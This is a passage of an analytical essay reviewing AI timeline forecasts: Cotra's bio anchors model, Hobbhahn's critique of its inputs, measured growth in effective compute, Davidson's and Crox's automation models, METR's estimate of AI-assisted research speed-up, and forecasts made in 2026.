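Some evidence suggests that AI now also speeds up engineering work. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

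Even with faster coding, developers still need computation to test new ideas. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but not in large ones. Developers may therefore need large experiments to find out which ideas work, however quickly AI produces new ones.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the overall effect inside one company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one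 depending on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the speed-up. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its models also began improving about twice as fast. Nobody attributed that to AI assistance, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the timing well and would mean that AI assistance explains much less than 80% of the speed-up.

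There is a similar dispute about pretraining. Pachocki (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026) published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Using 13 of these models, Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Loss also falls when developers use more computation, so these figures don't give a halving time for algorithms. The forum user gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computation at once. Loss also leaves out part of the progress because, as Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) points out, it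 doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

Hobbhahn was right that AI would speed up AI research, but nobody has yet measured this effect separately from other changes that happened at the same time.

### Hardware

Only one of Hobbhahn's changes lengthened timelines, his assumption that the price of computation halves every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5. This change was small. By 2036, a dollar would buy about 1.6 times less computation than in Cotra's forecast.

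He withdrew the change in December 2023. His estimate had relied on how fast chips process 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train AI with shorter number formats and on tensor cores, circuits designed for multiplying matrices. He wrote that hardware improves faster than Moore's law, under which performance doubles every two years, when both are taken into account. He cited *Trends in machine learning hardware*, a 2023 study he wrote with Epoch AI.

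*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a more recent Epoch AI figure of 30% annual growth in the computation a dollar buys. At that rate it doubles every 2.6 years, which is between Cotra's figure and the one Hobbhahn withdrew. The move to number formats with fewer bits might explain why his 2023 figure is faster. But that source of progress will run out, because a number needs at least one bit, so his original forecast may prove more accurate in the long run than he came to think.

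### Growth in effective compute

Alexander compares the forecast growth in effective compute with the actual growth. The figures come from John Crox, who compiled them in 2025, mostly from Epoch AI's data, to check a later version of Cotra's model. Alexander gives only the measured growth in computation, not the forecast, so the 2.8 below is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms.

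| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. She didn't allow for developers training their models for longer, which added to the growth in computation. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the total shortfall in her forecast on a logarithmic scale. The measured figure of 3.0 for algorithms is close to the result of Ho's 2024 study, so the same doubts apply to it. Even so, computation alone grew as much as Cotra had forecast for computation and algorithms combined, so effective compute would have outpaced her forecast even if she had been right about algorithms.

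Hobbhahn's best-guess rates for algorithms and hardware would have raised the forecast only from 3.6-fold to about 4.3-fold a year. He chose the right input to change but changed it much too little. The measurement also casts doubt on Cotra's limits. A threefold saving every year from 2020 to 2025 compounds to 243-fold, more than the 100-fold she allowed by 2100 for the lifetime and short horizon anchors. If the measurement is right, a forecaster who corrects the rate also has to raise the limits.

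## What changing the inputs does to the forecast, and what it can show

Hobbhahn's best-guess inputs move the median date by 16 years, from about 2052 to about 2036, but he doesn't say how much each change contributes. A simplified calculation, which neither he nor Cotra made, gives a rough idea. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the wait until a developer can afford the training run is

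$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{required FLOP} / \text{available FLOP})}{\log(\text{yearly growth})}$$

The medium horizon anchor requires 3e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, so the gap is 11 orders of magnitude. Cotra forecasts 3.6-fold growth a year. At that rate, each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years, and the gap closes in about 2040.

This leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress and the ceiling on what developers can spend. The last column of the table includes them, using her price and spending forecasts and her 1,000-fold limit for this anchor.

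| Inputs for the medium horizon anchor | Growth per year | Required FLOP | Date with steady growth | Date with Cotra's budgets and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 3e34 | 2040 | 2043 |
| Hobbhahn's algorithmic progress only | 4.5-fold | 3e34 | 2037 | 2043 |
| Hobbhahn's model size only | 3.6-fold | 6e31 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Both | 4.5-fold | 6e31 | 2033 | 2034 |

With the limits in place, faster algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the date, because even at Cotra's rate algorithms reach their limit in 2040, about three years before the budget is large enough. The smaller model brings the date forward by eight years. For the short horizon anchor, Hobbhahn's rate of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by a year or two, and his model size by about seven years. So if he kept Cotra's limits, most of the change in his median comes from his claim about the size of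 brains, which nobody has tested. Little of it comes from his claim about algorithms, which later measurements support.

The long horizon anchor probably explains why Hobbhahn's 75th percentile moved further than his median, from about 2085 to about 2052. The anchor's requirement never falls below 1e34 FLOP under Cotra's inputs, which is more than anyone could afford by 2050, but it can fall to 2e31 FLOP under his, which becomes affordable in the mid-2040s.

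Using the measured growth rate changes the forecast more than using Hobbhahn's rate. At the measured 10.7-fold a year, the simple formula gives 2031 with Cotra's requirement and 2028 with Hobbhahn's. His 500-fold reduction in the requirement then brings the date forward by less than three years, compared with five at the growth Cotra forecast. The short and long horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is almost 13 years at the forecast growth and about seven at the measured growth. Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that the differences between the horizon anchors hardly matter next to algorithmic progress therefore seems too strong.

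The 2031 date also requires developers to use about 900,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 took, with algorithms over 100,000 times as efficient as those of 2020. That gain in efficiency is more than a hundred times the maximum Cotra allowed for this anchor. If her limit held, growth in computation alone would have to close the remaining gap, which would take until about 2034 even if budgets allowed it.

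### Adding AI that speeds up research

Cotra and Hobbhahn both used a fixed rate of algorithmic progress. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in which AI can do a larger fraction of the economy's tasks, including AI research, as effective compute grows. This speeds up progress in algorithms and chips and attracts more investment, which produces AI that can do still more. Davidson's central estimate was that AI needs two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another four to go from 20% to all of them. According to Alexander, this change moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

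A commenter on AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2025 forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, considers this omission the main reason Cotra's dates were too late. The omission matters for what happens next, but it can't explain much of the error so far. Effective compute was already outgrowing her forecast between 2020 and 2025, and Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI improving itself had barely begun to have an effect.

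John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025 with two changes, and he reported the effect of each:

- The interactive version of the model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Crox raised this to about 12-fold, using Epoch AI's data, which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.
- He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Since Davidson's model has six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, this lowered the requirement from 1e36 to about 2e32 effective FLOP. Without the first change, it moved the date to 2032.

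Both changes together gave a date of late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios. In the central one, he assumed growth would slow as training runs became too expensive, while in the aggressive one it continued at its current pace. With the conservative scenario included, the dates ranged from 2026 to 2035 and averaged 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth figures, but Crox's judgement about automation had a larger effect. By Crox's account, the growth figures alone bring the forecast only to late 2034.

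That judgement is much less certain than the growth figures. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and admitted the number was hard to base on data. His best evidence was a METR test in which the leading models scored about as well as human researchers when both had around four hours. The test consists of self-contained engineering problems, but a researcher's job includes much more.

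Crox and Hobbhahn both lowered the requirement by several orders of magnitude, but Crox started from what AI could already do, while Hobbhahn started from the brain. Crox's approach is better because people can recheck it with each new generation of models. It still relies partly on biology, though, because Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation draws partly on how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

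### Whether the inputs follow the date

If a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing the inputs, the model's output may only reflect what the forecaster already believed. Yudkowsky made this objection to Cotra's forecast in 2021. He cited an old joke that strong AI is always predicted to be thirty years away, and suspected that her model had enough loosely determined inputs to produce the usual answer.

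The objection came up again in the comments on his 2025 post. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had given Hobbhahn feedback on his critique, recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Someone replied that if the model could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, he might as well admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own still played a central role.

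Hobbhahn gives a similar account in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, saying that the longer he looked at Cotra's assumptions, the more conservative they seemed. He listed his disagreements before running the model, so he didn't simply adjust the inputs until he got the date he wanted, but he may still have looked harder at the conservative assumptions than at the optimistic ones. His list also includes a reason unrelated to any particular input, which is that AI was moving faster than he had expected and people who work on it full-time tend to have shorter timelines. He writes that this made him less sceptical of early dates. He later withdrew his only disagreement that pointed to longer timelines, which was about hardware.

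It is more useful to ask whether anyone can check an input without knowing the date of TAI. Researchers can check the rate of algorithmic progress, at least roughly, by retraining old models and comparing them with new ones. Model size is harder to check. Cotra's estimate assumes that engineered devices fall short of natural ones by a similar margin in different fields. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post who generally defends her approach calls the evidence for this very small and fragile. The commenter suggests deciding in advance what to measure, comparing more devices, and repeating the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000 to see whether the gap behaves consistently. Hobbhahn's figure of a third of a brain would need similar support.

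Karnofsky defended Cotra's model as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If scaling up existing methods would eventually work, then by the time developers can afford to do that, someone will probably have built TAI either that way or in some cheaper way. This makes the forecast a soft upper limit, which Hobbhahn's changes lower. Karnofsky also pointed out that people drew very different conclusions from the same analysis. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had medians of 15 years or less. This spread is a good reply to the charge that the model automatically produces a forecast of thirty years, but it also means the model can't narrow the date much until people agree on the inputs.

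Yudkowsky replied that the upper limit holds only if the method works at all. He expected GPT models trained with the methods of the time to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if they were scaled up. This prediction now looks wrong. Alexander notes that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, though he thinks reasoning models broke one trend when they arrived in 2024.

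Yudkowsky preferred to admit ignorance. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, he summarised his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. Another commenter argued that fleshing out a single unlikely hypothesis should barely change a person's overall view. The defender of Cotra's approach thought that someone with only vague opinions could reasonably change them a lot in response to even a very error-prone argument, provided it had some connection to reality. On that view, a critique like Hobbhahn's is worth making even if the model is poor, because the people who read it were already using the model.

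### Fixed rates and false confidence

Hobbhahn also objected that Cotra's model treats each halving time as a known number. Her distribution for the requirement spans 22 orders of magnitude, but her model includes almost no uncertainty about how fast the world approaches it. In the simple calculation above, varying only the halving time, between one and four years, moves the date between 2035 and 2041.

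Alexander says Hobbhahn was right about both this point and the direction of the error in algorithmic progress, but notes that Hobbhahn had two more years of data than Cotra. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and gave readers tools to change them. Her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median Alexander now considers current. He thinks that if she had entered the rates as distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on them.

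Hobbhahn identified this problem but didn't fix it. His best guess also uses fixed rates, and he widened the spread only by hand, in his independent impression. Using a distribution would have helped only if it was wide enough, since one that stayed within his range of 1.3 to 1.6 years would have missed almost all the later measurements.

### Hobbhahn's dated claims

None of his three median dates has arrived yet. The latest is his personal median of 2041, which he abandoned within about a year. He has also said that he wouldn't be that surprised if AI could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage by 2033, but it is too early to judge that.

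His change from 2041 to "2030 or earlier" may not be a move of at least eleven years, because the two dates may not refer to the same event. In one of the notes he added to the post, he gives the new median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). In the same note he calls himself "mostly confused" about TAI, because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. He doesn't report rerunning the model. He writes that Kokotajlo's arguments had moved him towards shorter timelines several times, and that reality so far seemed to follow Kokotajlo's predictions more than his own. No later revision of his forecast is known.

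In a review of the post written after publication, Hobbhahn made a bolder claim, putting "substantial probability mass" on an AI that could automate most current jobs before 2026. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, forecasters gave their median times until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely: 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra, and 40 for Ege Erdil. Hobbhahn's claim covered a broader set of jobs, though a smaller share of them, and its date was even earlier than Kokotajlo's median.

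It didn't happen. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Hobbhahn never said what probability he meant by "substantial", so the miss doesn't prove he was badly calibrated, but the claim was clearly too aggressive. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. This very large gain in 13 months suggests he was more wrong about the date than the direction. The score still doesn't amount to doing most jobs, because the index leaves out physical work and everything an employee does besides completing well-specified projects.

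### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 | A developer can afford the computation to train TAI | 2036 |
| Matthew Barnett, December 2025 | TAI as Cotra defined it | About 2045 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
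| Forecasting Research Institute, polled April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Barnett's comment on Yudkowsky's post shows how much the definition matters. He thinks a median of around 2050 is still reasonable for the tenfold increase in growth that Cotra had in mind, and that nothing so far has falsified her forecast. Someone could agree with him and still expect AI to take over most programming within two years.

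The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, has moved its dates earlier three times this year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029, and Lifland brought his forward from early 2032. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone substantially and deliberately slows development. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

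The November change was a response to METR's estimate that AI assistance explains most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but nostalgebraist disputes that estimate. If large-scale reinforcement learning is the main cause of the speed-up instead, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about a much more demanding event, and its dates assume that the event happens this century. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, have done badly on AI before. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion recalls that in 2022 they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. In 2020, Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025.
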